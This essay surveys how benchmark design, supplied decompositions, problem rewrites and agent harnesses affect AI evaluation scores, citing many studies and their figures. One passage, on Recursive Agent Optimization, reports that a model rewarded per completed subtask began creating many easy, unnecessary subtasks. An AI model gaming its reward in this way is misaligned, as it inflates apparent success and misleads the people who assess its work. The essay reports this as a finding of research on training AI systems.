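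FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics, uses this kind of format. Authors have to give each problem a definite answer, such as a number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and make it hard to guess. A mathematician with a new theorem can't simply ask for a proof. They have to find something the theorem makes it possible to calculate and confirm that only one answer is right. The solver then knows what to look for, what form it takes and that it exists. (Open mathematical problems, which may offer none of these assurances, come later.)

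Multiple-choice tasks settle even more in advance, because the designers list the correct answer among the options. In one of METR's shortest tasks, the model has to choose which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands), and one of the options is `run.sh`.

Such formats are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see whether they measured what they claimed to, a property called construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 or 2020 through 2024, depending on the conference. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each benchmark. When two reviewers rated the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is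 perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

- *Scoring.* 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of the scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else.
- *Answers.* 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, and 38.5% asked for answers of a few words. Longer free answers were slightly more common, at 46.4%.
- *Tasks.* Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. 28.5% relied entirely on artificial ones.
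- *Sources.* 43.3% included questions that the researchers wrote by hand, and 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks.
- *Evidence.* 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

A benchmark that reuses questions also keeps their writers' decisions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger ones. These numbers can also help a solver, since an approach that leads to ugly fractions is probably wrong.

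Output formats can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models to produce. Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

### The case for specifying tasks well

Detailed instructions make scoring fairer. Without a specified function name, a model could solve the type-hint problem and still fail for choosing another name, which would not reflect its ability. Clear instructions also make results comparable, because if models had to guess what the author wanted, differences in scores would partly reflect lucky guesses. Deng and colleagues add that engineers often work from written specifications, though they accept that real tasks can be underspecified and that their benchmark could also be interesting without the requirements.

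Human judgement cannot easily replace a precise specification and a test. METR points out that tests are quick and reusable and need no reviewer. The maintainers who reviewed fixes for METR also rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had once accepted. That much noise would make it hard for a benchmark to separate models whose scores differ by only a few points.

These are good reasons to tell the solver anything it could not find out, but not to tell it everything. In OpenAI's second audit, the investigating agents could search each project's code, which let them separate ambiguities that a solver could resolve by reading the code from details that nobody could reasonably infer. A designer who supplied only those details would keep the scoring fair and leave more of the structuring to the model.

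Tests often prevent designers from leaving the decomposition to the model. If Open Library's tests call separate functions for fetching, converting and queueing a record, the instructions have to name those functions, and the names reveal the decomposition. Tests that submitted an ISBN and checked the resulting record would allow any division of the work, but they would take more effort to write, since the existing tests come with the original fix. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. It cites GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, as a more expensive alternative to automatic scoring.

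## Experiments that supply or withhold a decomposition

One way to find out how much a benchmark's built-in decisions help is to keep the task fixed and vary how much of the plan the solver receives. (Rewriting the problem so that its subgoals become explicit is a related method, which comes later.)

A solver can fail because it never found a workable plan or because it made mistakes while following one. A decomposition supplies the plan but doesn't necessarily prevent the mistakes, so comparing results with and without the decomposition can sometimes distinguish the two causes.

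### Hints for a simulated intern

Trainee-Bench puts an agent in the role of an intern at a simulated company. The instructions leave out information the agent needs, which it has to find by reading manuals or asking simulated colleagues. Each task has several checkpoints, and the score is the share the agent passes.

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o scored 0.24 on its own on a subset of the hard tasks, and 0.83 with a series of hints from people. Letting the agent learn from its own earlier attempts added only 0.04. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent's weakness at exploring and using past experience.

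The hints contained more than planning advice, though. In one task, the agent has to read population densities from heatmaps, then choose the advertising channels that reach the most people within a budget. That choice is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items whose total cost stays under a limit.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Correct population densities | 0.62 |
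| Advice to treat the task as a knapsack problem | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Shapley's method attributes 0.46 of the 0.69 gain to the plan (the knapsack advice) and 0.23 to the data (the densities), so lacking the plan lowered the agent's score more in this task. With the plan alone, the agent still misread the maps and gave a wrong answer, though that answer scored 0.85.

In the other worked example, the agent had to pick a date for a team event and plan the best itinerary. It scored 0.17 alone and 0.72 after people gave it the valid dates and all the data files. Neither telling it which data to use nor giving it the full strategy changed the score, because it kept getting the calculations wrong. The valid dates are part of the answer, so the increase is weak evidence about the value of a plan.

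The comparison with self-improvement also needs care, because the people giving hints had an easier job: they could write each hint for the problem in front of the agent. In a two-day version of the test, the agent received feedback on the checkpoints it had missed, such as advice to ask the personnel department who maintains the website. The next day it faced the same kinds of task with different details, and GPT-4o's overall score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Fu and colleagues found that the agent often failed at a different checkpoint the second time, so the earlier feedback no longer applied.

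Newer models need hints less than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Without hints, GPT-4o scored 0.19 on the benchmark's hard tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56. The hint experiment tested only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much a current model would gain.

### Why the parts score higher than the whole

Some benchmarks include an expert-written decomposition and report scores for both the parts and the whole. SciCode (Tian and colleagues, 2024) divides 80 scientific programming problems into 338 subproblems. At the benchmark's release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26% of the subproblems in the test set but 4.6% of the complete problems. CritPt, a 2025 physics benchmark, pairs 71 research-style challenges with 190 smaller checkpoints. The best model at its launch solved around 5% of the full challenges without tools. Both results are too old to show what current models can do, but they illustrate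 a pattern that continues in newer benchmarks.

The models in SciCode worked through the experts' subproblems in order, so they had the plan for the whole problem and still failed most of the time. Poor planning therefore can't explain the gap between their results on individual steps and on whole problems.

Even a solver that plans perfectly succeeds less often on a whole task than on each of its parts, because a mistake on any part fails the whole task. If a task has *n* parts and the solver gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. With ten parts and a 90% success rate on each, it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

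More recently, *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital administration tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, or about 12.6 each. The last column below shows how many whole tasks each agent would complete if its errors were independent and every task had the average number of subtasks.

| Agent | Subtasks | Whole tasks | Expected if errors were independent |
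|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading a list of page elements | 89.7% | 51.9% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tool, seeing screenshots | 78.4% | 36.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use system, seeing screenshots | 82.8% | 26.7% | 9% |

All three agents completed more whole tasks than they would have if their errors were independent, because their mistakes cluster in some tasks and leave others free of errors. This clustering explains why GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on subtasks but worse on whole tasks when both saw screenshots. Claude's failed subtasks were concentrated in 86 tasks, with about 4.3 in each, while GPT-5.4 had fewer failed subtasks spread over 99 tasks. The gap between subtask and whole-task scores therefore depends on how many subtasks the experts marked and how the errors are distributed across tasks, so it doesn't measure how badly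 an agent plans.

Grading mistakes also widen the gap, because an agent fails the whole task if even one subtask is wrongly marked as failed. A language model judges 521 of the subtasks, and in a check it agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time.

The agents in the table also had help with planning. Their prompts included "portal guidance", which Bedi and colleagues describe as general advice rather than step-by-step solutions. But their sample guidance for insurance approvals is specific to the task. It lists which tabs to open, in what order, and what to record from each, and it marks which of these steps count towards the score. Agents generally completed more tasks with the guidance than without it.

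Changing how pages were presented to the model, without adding anything to the plan, also made a large difference. With the same guidance and the benchmark's standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks from screenshots and 51.9% when it received a list of labelled buttons and fields. With the list, it could click a named button instead of working out where the button was on the screen. On most of the additional tasks it completed, it must have struggled to read or operate the pages from screenshots.

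Designers can also provide help through training instead of the prompt. Bedi and colleagues wrote complete step-by-step instructions for the tasks, which they did not use for the reported benchmark scores. They used the instructions to generate successful examples of 100 tasks, then trained the open model Qwen 3.5 on those examples. The trained model completed 40% of 35 other tasks from the description alone, a gain of 23 percentage points. Although the test supplied no plan, the training examples came from plans that people wrote. With only 35 test tasks, each one changes the score by almost three points.

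### Giving an agent the subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested the same agents with and without a decomposition on 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In the unguided version, the agent has to find a secret string on a deliberately vulnerable system. In the guided version, it first answers a series of questions that lead towards the string, such as which file contains the weakness.

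The questions made little difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the string in 17.5% of tasks without them and 15.0% with them, while GPT-4o went from 12.5% to 17.5%. With 40 tasks, that is one fewer task for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two more for GPT-4o. The guided agents also had to use some of their limited steps to answer the questions, which could offset the benefit of a better plan.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench tasks when given 30 attempts at each, so current models can find these decompositions without the questions, at least with repeated attempts. Some of the tasks and their solutions have been public for years, so the models may have memorized parts of the solutions.

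### Leaving out what the solver would need to know

An evaluator can also start with a full task description and remove parts of it. GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work, normally gives the model a detailed request and the relevant files. For one experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to about 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and had trouble working out the missing context.

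The result fits the idea that detailed requests leave less of the work to the model. But the missing text included both things a solver could work out, such as where to find the data, and things it could only guess, such as the format a client wants. The same was true when Deng and colleagues cut the instructions in SWE-bench Pro.

People leave out a lot of detail in ordinary requests. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of a robot task and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one movement and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. For the longer tasks, people described only about a fifth as many separate movements as the task required, writing "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" rather than listing each object. A benchmark that lists every step is therefore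 easier, in this respect, than many ordinary requests. However, the participants were writing for people and might have given a robot more detail.

### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

The Tower of Hanoi is a cleaner test because its best method is well known and short enough to fit in a prompt. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution without changing the method.

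Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they report that the models solved small towers but failed completely once there were enough discs. They then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same number of discs.

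The researchers took this as evidence that the models were poor at following exact logical steps as well as finding them. Critics blamed the test. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest lists wouldn't fit within their output limits. Several models succeeded when asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs. Lawsen also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles that the models failed in the same study had no solution.

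The output limit is a good explanation for failures on the largest towers but a poor one for those on smaller towers. If each move takes ten tokens to write, fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 64,000 available. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room unless the model writes the list several times while thinking.

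Small errors could explain much of the rest. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete 255 moves (eight discs) about 77% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it will complete 255 moves about 8% of the time and 1,023 almost never. One would therefore expect a model with a good plan and a small, steady error rate to collapse suddenly as the puzzles get longer. This doesn't explain everything, since the models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, where one would expect more.

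Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out the moves. The recursive solution appears in many programming textbooks, so a model can reproduce it from memory, and a computer can then run it to make the moves without error. Lawsen's result shows that the models had access to the plan, but not that they could carry it out themselves, which the test with the supplied algorithm had measured.

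### A million moves, one at a time

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues described a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Language models made every move, and the system solved a tower of 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves without an error. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long chains of reasoning.

MAKER divides the puzzle as finely as possible.

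1. Each call to the model asks for a single move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one.
2. The rule is to move the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction on every other turn, and to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc on the turns between.
3. The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these are more likely to be wrong.

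The voting makes a large difference. Suppose the model gives the right move 99.8% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, which is the worst case for a vote. The probability that a wrong move gets three votes ahead is then roughly (0.002 ÷ 0.998)^3, or eight in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of making no mistake is about 99%. Without voting, a model with the same accuracy would probably fail within the first thousand moves. This assumes that the votes are independent. If the model always misread a certain position, more votes would not correct the error.

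MAKER shows that an unreliable solver can carry out a very long plan if something breaks the work into small steps and checks each one. It doesn't show that the model can find the plan, because people divided the work into single moves, wrote the rule for choosing them, and decided what each call would see. GPS's users supplied less when they ranked the discs, since GPS still had to work out the moves. MAKER's method also depends on a puzzle in which the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move. Software repair has no obvious equivalent, because the next useful step may depend on something the agent read an hour earlier.

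The two Hanoi experiments are broadly compatible because they gave models different amounts of help. The Apple study put the algorithm in the prompt, but its models still had to carry it out over hundreds of moves in one answer. MAKER also gave the model a plan, and it tracked the model's place and caught its mistakes as well.

### Subgoals written by another model

People don't have to write the decomposition. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested phone-operating agents on the same tasks in different apps, such as setting an alarm in different clock apps. Eleven agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the apps from an older benchmark and on 27.3% in new apps.

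To see whether planning help would close this gap, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of subgoals from the instruction alone. It never saw the app, so the list couldn't mention particular buttons. Five agents run on the researchers' own machines then attempted the tasks with and without the list.

In five categories of app, including messaging, maps and clocks, the subgoals raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%. The gain was 6.2 points in the familiar apps and 2.3 in the new ones, so the gap between them grew. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of −2.0 to 14.8 and −0.6 to 5.2. In the other five categories, including calendars, notes and music, the subgoals lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8%. Across all 5,165 pairs of runs, the agents did about half a percentage point worse with the subgoals.

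Tran and colleagues suggest that subgoals specify what an agent should do but not where to find the controls in an unfamiliar app. That would explain why the list helped so little in new apps, but not why it hurt performance in half of the categories. The subgoals may sometimes have been wrong for the app, or may have distracted agents that were managing without them. The effect also varied between agents. One gained 9.6 points in the first group of categories, and another lost 10.7 in the second. The comparison left out the strongest models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, which might have used a plan better or needed one less.

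### Agents that decide when to divide a task

A list of subtasks written before the work starts can't reflect what the agent discovers later. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GAD, in which an agent starts on the whole task and can divide it along the way. To do so, it must name the subtasks, say how to check each one, and cite evidence from its work so far that justifies the division. Other copies of the model then take on the subtasks.

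With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 71.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 57.3% for the best single agent. Among systems with a fixed division of labour, one with preset roles, such as those in a software company, solved 46.1%, and one that passed work along a chain solved 58.4%. On 51 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, GAD solved only one more than the best single agent.

GAD also checks results and shares information in ways that the simpler systems don't, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing tasks. Shen and colleagues therefore reran the tasks that GAD had chosen to divide, with division switched off. The number solved fell from 7 to 3 out of 15 on Terminal-Bench, and from 15 to 10 out of 24 on SWE-bench Pro. Across both benchmarks, that is a drop from 56% to 33%, with a standard error of around 11 points if the runs are treated as independent. This is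 decent evidence that division helped on the tasks the agent chose to divide, but the rerun didn't test the others. Qwen3.7-Plus, the other model in the study, divided only 2 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

Models can also learn when to divide a task. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained small models that could hand parts of a task to new copies of themselves, which could do the same, and compared them with models trained to work alone. On hard crafting puzzles, which involve making an item from ingredients that may themselves have to be made first, the delegating model succeeded 88% of the time and the model working alone 20%. Both had trained only on easier puzzles, and both had enough memory to hold the whole task, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the difference.

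The crafting puzzles suit this method unusually well because each recipe lists the parts, and each part is a smaller puzzle of the same kind. The designers built the decomposition into the world, and the model had to learn to use it. Questions that require web research have a less obvious structure, and the gain there was smaller, from 24% to 40% of 50 questions. The delegating model also took far more steps, averaging about 121 on questions that both models answered correctly, compared with about 5 for the other model.

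People still shaped how these models learned to delegate. In one trial, Gandhi and colleagues added a bonus for each subtask that a copy completed, and the model began to create many easy, unnecessary subtasks. Rewarding the proportion of subtasks completed, not the number, prevented this. The main crafting and web-research runs used neither bonus, so it is more reasonable to credit the model with deciding when to delegate in those runs. However, the researchers had supplied the ability to delegate and rewarded each copy for completing its own part.

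### When the plan was missing and when execution was

Evaluators can study the two problems in one experiment by first completing the plan and then varying only how the solver carries it out. Xu and Wu did this with three robot-control models on 120 simulated tasks, running each version of an instruction ten times.

The first experiment varied how much the instruction left out. On tasks with several movements, the model π0.5 succeeded about 23.5% of the time when the instruction listed every movement separately. Success fell by 7.6 points when the instruction grouped movements, as in "put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin", and by 10.4 points when it described the objects as a set. Both versions still named the action and the destination, so the loss came from leaving the model to work out the individual movements.

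Xu and Wu then gave the models every movement in full and changed only the delivery, adding nothing to the plan. Another model, π0-FAST, succeeded 8.2% of the time when it received all the steps at once and 19.5% when it received them one at a time. Returning the robot's arm to its starting position between steps raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 points. Xu and Wu found that a missing decomposition and unreliable execution both contributed to these robots' failures, and that most of the failures remained when the decomposition was supplied.

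Across the other experiments, lack of a plan was most clearly the obstacle when a task needed a method that the solver hadn't thought of. GPT-4o could solve the advertising task once it was told to treat it as a knapsack problem. Execution was the larger obstacle when the method was familiar or already in the prompt, as with the event itinerary, the hospital web pages and the Tower of Hanoi. GAD and the crafting puzzles are harder to classify because handing a subtask to a fresh copy of a model both changes the plan and reduces what each copy has to keep track of. Separating those effects would require another condition, in which one agent is given the same subtasks and works through them alone.

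## Experiments that restate the same problem

Kaplan and Simon's labelled chessboards made a puzzle easier without giving people a plan. Psychologists also study the effect of wording with isomorphs, which are puzzles that look different but have the same states, legal moves and shortest solution. If people take much longer to solve one isomorph than another, the size of the problem space can't be the reason.

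### Monsters, globes and the Tower of Hanoi

In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised the three-disc Tower of Hanoi as a series of stories. In one family of stories, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes, and each monster should end up with a globe of its own size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two versions:

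- *Move.* The monsters pass globes to one another, one at a time. A monster holding two globes may pass on only the larger. No globe may go to a monster that is holding a larger one.
- *Change.* The monsters keep their globes but make them grow or shrink, one at a time. If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change. No globe may change to the size of a globe held by a larger monster.

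In Move, the globes are the discs and the monsters are the pegs. In Change, the monsters are the discs, and the size of a monster's globe shows which peg it is on.

Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long to solve Change problems as Move problems. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of versions. The easiest, the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs, took 1.83 minutes, and the hardest took 29.39 minutes, about 16 times as long.

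The researchers attribute the difference in solving times to how much a person must hold in mind to check whether a move is legal. Comparing two globes held by the same monster is quick. Comparing globes held by different monsters takes longer, and in Change the solver must also imagine the new size before comparing anything. These delays are too short to explain the difference directly, but they have a larger indirect effect. People spent most of their time on slow moves that left them no closer to the goal, then finished with a rapid run of correct moves that took about a minute in every version. According to Kotovsky and Kushmerick, people at first could not plan even two moves ahead because remembering and applying the rules took up too much of their memory, but they could plan once they had learned the rules well. On this account, the harder wording used up the memory people needed for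 finding subgoals, rather than hiding anything from them.

Other changes of wording make no measurable difference to solving times, as psychologists found when they replaced the missionaries and cannibals of the river-crossing puzzle with other pairs of creatures, such as elves and men. But the medium can matter even when the puzzle stays the same. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could directly manipulate the Change puzzle solved it in half the time taken by those using paper and pencil.

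People who know how to solve a problem can fail at first to use that knowledge when the same problem comes in another form. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people trained on a Move problem and then attempted Change problems. The training made no difference on their first attempt at the new puzzle and clearly helped only on the third.

A language model can reread the rules whenever it likes, so the explanation from human memory doesn't carry over directly. The experimental design does.

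### Three kinds of rewrite

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, rewrote problems from eight public benchmarks of mathematics, logic and code. They used 1,064 problems for the analysis and held back another 1,064. Eight models attempted each version with the same instruction to reason step by step. The rewrites came in three kinds:

- *Decomposition* lists intermediate goals without giving their answers.
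- *Typed reformulation* turns the task into another type of reasoning, for example by presenting a calculation as a check.
- *Concept reduction* strips away the story. It has three levels, from removing unnecessary narrative to writing the problem almost entirely in symbols.

Each rewrite had to keep the original problem's meaning, constraints, goal and answer format. The language model that wrote it never saw the correct answer and was not allowed to add results that would require solving the problem. Automatic checks, a second model and human reviewers then screened the rewrites for violations. Two people independently judged 240 of the approved rewrites and agreed on 95% of them.

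These rules keep the answer the same but still let a rewrite add task-specific structure. For example, they would arguably allow a rewrite of the chessboard puzzle that tells the solver to count the squares of each colour, since that instruction adds no fact and gives no result.

On average, the models solved 56.0% of the analysis problems when given the original statements. The average rises to 83.6% if a problem counts as solved when the model succeeds with the original or any of the rewrites. Every model gained at least 21 percentage points. The higher figure assumes an oracle that picks a version the model can solve whenever there is one.

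In one coding task, the original instruction was to add a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) to a list, and GPT-4o-mini altered the existing list and failed the test. When a typed reformulation changed the question to what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. The rewrite did change what the model attended to, but it may mainly have cleared up an ambiguity about what the test required, as supplying a missing function name would.

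### How much of the gain is luck

Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4o-mini, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original statement, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Original statement, three attempts | 50.3% |
| Original statement, six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
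| Original and the stored rewrites of all three kinds | 76.0% |

Of the total gain of 32.3 points, 11.1 come from trying six times and another 5.5 from changing the wording freely. The remaining 15.7 points, about half, are the best estimate of what the three kinds of rewrite add. This estimate may be too high, because a rewrite that changes a problem more will also change the model's answer more often, and under oracle selection more varied answers raise the score even if no single version is better.

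GPT-4o-mini is also an awkward choice for the only control. Given the original statements, it scored 14.8 points higher on the held-out problems than on the analysis problems, while the other seven models scored 4.5 points higher on average. Something about the analysis problems seems to have lowered its score, which would leave more room for any rewrite to raise it.

Decomposition raised the average score from 56.0% to 60.5%. GPT-4o-mini gained 19.3 points, but the other seven models gained only about 2.4 on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best score on the original statements, lost 2.7. Concept reduction averaged 68.6%, but that figure is harder to interpret because it takes the best of three levels for each problem, while decomposition had only one rewrite per problem.

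An earlier experiment did not use the oracle. *RM-PoT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had the small model GLM-4-9B rewrite each mathematics problem, write programs to solve the new versions, and choose the final answer by a vote. The model always made sixteen attempts in total, split across one, two or four rewrites. Using four rewrites instead of one raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.1 points on three sets of school-level and entrance-exam problems.

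The same model rewrote and solved the problems, so these gains can't have come from a stronger model's help. In one problem, a customer paid $1.90 more than half of an item's original price. The model's first program used half of the discounted price, and the rewrite corrected this misreading. Some other rewrites lowered the success rate, and the researchers don't know why simple rewording sometimes helps.

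### Choosing a rewrite in advance

In practice, someone has to choose a rewrite before knowing whether it works. Zhang and colleagues found that the right choice depends on the type of problem. On classification problems, where the solver chooses among options, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6. That loss is strong evidence that typed reformulation doesn't suit classification, because it got credit for its best version whenever there were several. Concept reduction did best on questions about explanations and causes, raising accuracy by 33.7 points on the former and 23.2 on the latter, though it had three chances at each question.

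They turned these results into a rule and tested it on the held-out problems. GPT-4o chose a rewrite for each problem or left it unchanged, either with the rule or without it. As a control, they also chose at random, with about the same mix of rewrites.

| Who chose | Problems rewritten | Change on those problems | Accuracy on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original statements) | none | – | 61.7% |
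| GPT-4o unaided | 19.5% | −5.6 points | 60.0% |
| Random choice | 18.1% | +0.8 | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o with the learned rule | 18.7% | +11.0 | 63.8% |

The 11.0-point gain is an average over eight models. It falls to 8.1 without Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, which gained 31.2. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the random choice than with the learned rule. Some of the comparison figures are hard to reconcile. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.0 point on the problems GPT-4o chose unaided but 6.7 points on the whole set, although four-fifths of the statements hadn't changed. The figures for the learned rule are consistent with one another, so the finding that it helped is more reliable than the exact size of its lead.

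Across all problems, the rule added about two points, while oracle selection had added 27.6 on the analysis set. Most of that gap comes from the difficulty of recognising useful rewrites. A language model wrote rewrites that let the solvers answer many problems they had missed, but GPT-4o couldn't tell from the text which ones would help. When GPT-4o chose unaided, the solvers went wrong on 13.0% of the problems they had previously got right, compared with 1.3% under the rule.

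People and the model also share credit for the rewrites. People took the three kinds of rewrite from the literature on human problem solving and wrote the rules each rewrite had to follow. This help was mostly general-purpose, because the model still had to work out each problem's intermediate goals. The learned rule came from comparing thousands of graded answers, which a solver facing one new problem doesn't have.

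These results don't establish how much wording matters to the strongest models of 2026. The benchmarks date from 2020 to 2023, the solvers included small and older models, and GPT-4o, which chose badly, came out in 2024. The held-out problems also came from the same eight benchmarks, so the rule may not work on others.

### Altered puzzles and problems that turn on one observation

Most of those benchmark problems can be solved as stated. Insight puzzles test restructuring more directly, if designers alter the famous ones so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, if the two missing corners of the chessboard are on the same side, they have different colours and dominoes can cover the board, but a solver that recites the usual proof will say they can't.

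Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered well-known puzzles until they were trivial. Leading models of the time did well on the originals but often failed the easy versions, giving reasoning that belonged to the original puzzle. They did better on problems that needed the same logic but were described differently. This comparison is close to an isomorph experiment, and it suggests that the models failed because the easy versions resembled famous puzzles, not because of the logic. The test is better at exposing recall than at proving insight, because a trivial puzzle needs no restructuring once the solver has read it carefully. The results are also weak evidence about models released since.

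Programming contests supply new problems that do need a change of view. In an old example, ants walk along a plank at the same speed, turn round when they meet, and fall off at the ends. The task is to find when the last one falls. Two ants that meet and turn round look exactly like two ants that walk past each other, so a program doesn't need to simulate the collisions. The answer is the longest time any single ant would need to walk straight to the end it faces at the start.

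LiveCodeBench Pro (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of programming contest problems, which olympiad medallists sorted by the kind of thinking required. Models did relatively well on problems that require knowing a standard technique or working through a structured derivation. They did worse on problems that depend on a key observation, including many in game theory. Without tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. The medallists also compared failed programs and found that o3-mini's had more errors in the underlying idea than people's did, and fewer errors in the code.

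That analysis fits the view that models were better at carrying out solutions than at finding them, but it compares different problems. A more direct test would be to give models the key observation for each problem they failed and count how many they then solve.

The scores from 2025 are also out of date. Google reported a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Hard problems are rated above 3,000, and a contestant rated 2,887 would be expected to solve about a third of problems rated 3,000. An overall rating doesn't show whether the weakness on observation problems has shrunk along with the other weaknesses.

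At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and Google DeepMind's solved ten. Google's ten included one that no university team solved, about sending liquid through a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Google reports that its system gave each reservoir a priority value, which made the best setting of the ducts easy to compute, and then searched for the priorities that limited the flow most. The problem statement contains no priorities, so the system came up with this representation during the contest. The contest still supplied an exact goal, a guarantee that a solution existed, and a judge that marked each submission right or wrong.

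## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

A rewritten problem affects a model mainly when it reads the statement. A harness affects every step after that.

Most benchmarks keep the harness and change the model. For example, *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 engineering and research tasks in one standard harness, because developers often build a harness around a particular model, which makes the model's own contribution hard to isolate. A single harness makes the scores comparable, but it can't show whether the models would rank the same way in another. The reverse experiment keeps the model and the tasks and changes the harness. The larger studies do this for several models at once, which extends the two-by-two design to a full grid.

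### Splitting a score into four effects

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures. One builds the text the model receives at each step. Another carries out the model's action and updates the state of the run, including its history, files and remaining budget. The third determines when the run ends. Everything else should stay the same when the harness changes, including the tasks, the exact model version, the context window and the time limit.

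The experiment tested five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. There were four kinds of medical task, 107 tasks in all: calculating clinical scores, finding a fact in a long patient history, processing clinical data, and working through hospital and insurance web portals. Every model attempted every task three times in every harness, for a total of 8,025 runs.

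As with the household tasks earlier, Wang and colleagues divide the variation in scores for each kind of task among the model, the harness and their interaction. The three rounds of attempts also let them measure run-to-run variation separately.

Suppose the overall average is 50%, one model averages 60% across all harnesses, and one harness averages 55% across all models. The model effect is +10 points and the harness effect is +5, so together they should score 65%. If they average 70% over three rounds, the interaction is +5, meaning this harness suits this model unusually well. If one of those rounds scored 72%, the extra 2 points are run-to-run variation.

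The sums of the squared parts then give each one's share of the variation:

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical scores | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Web portals | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

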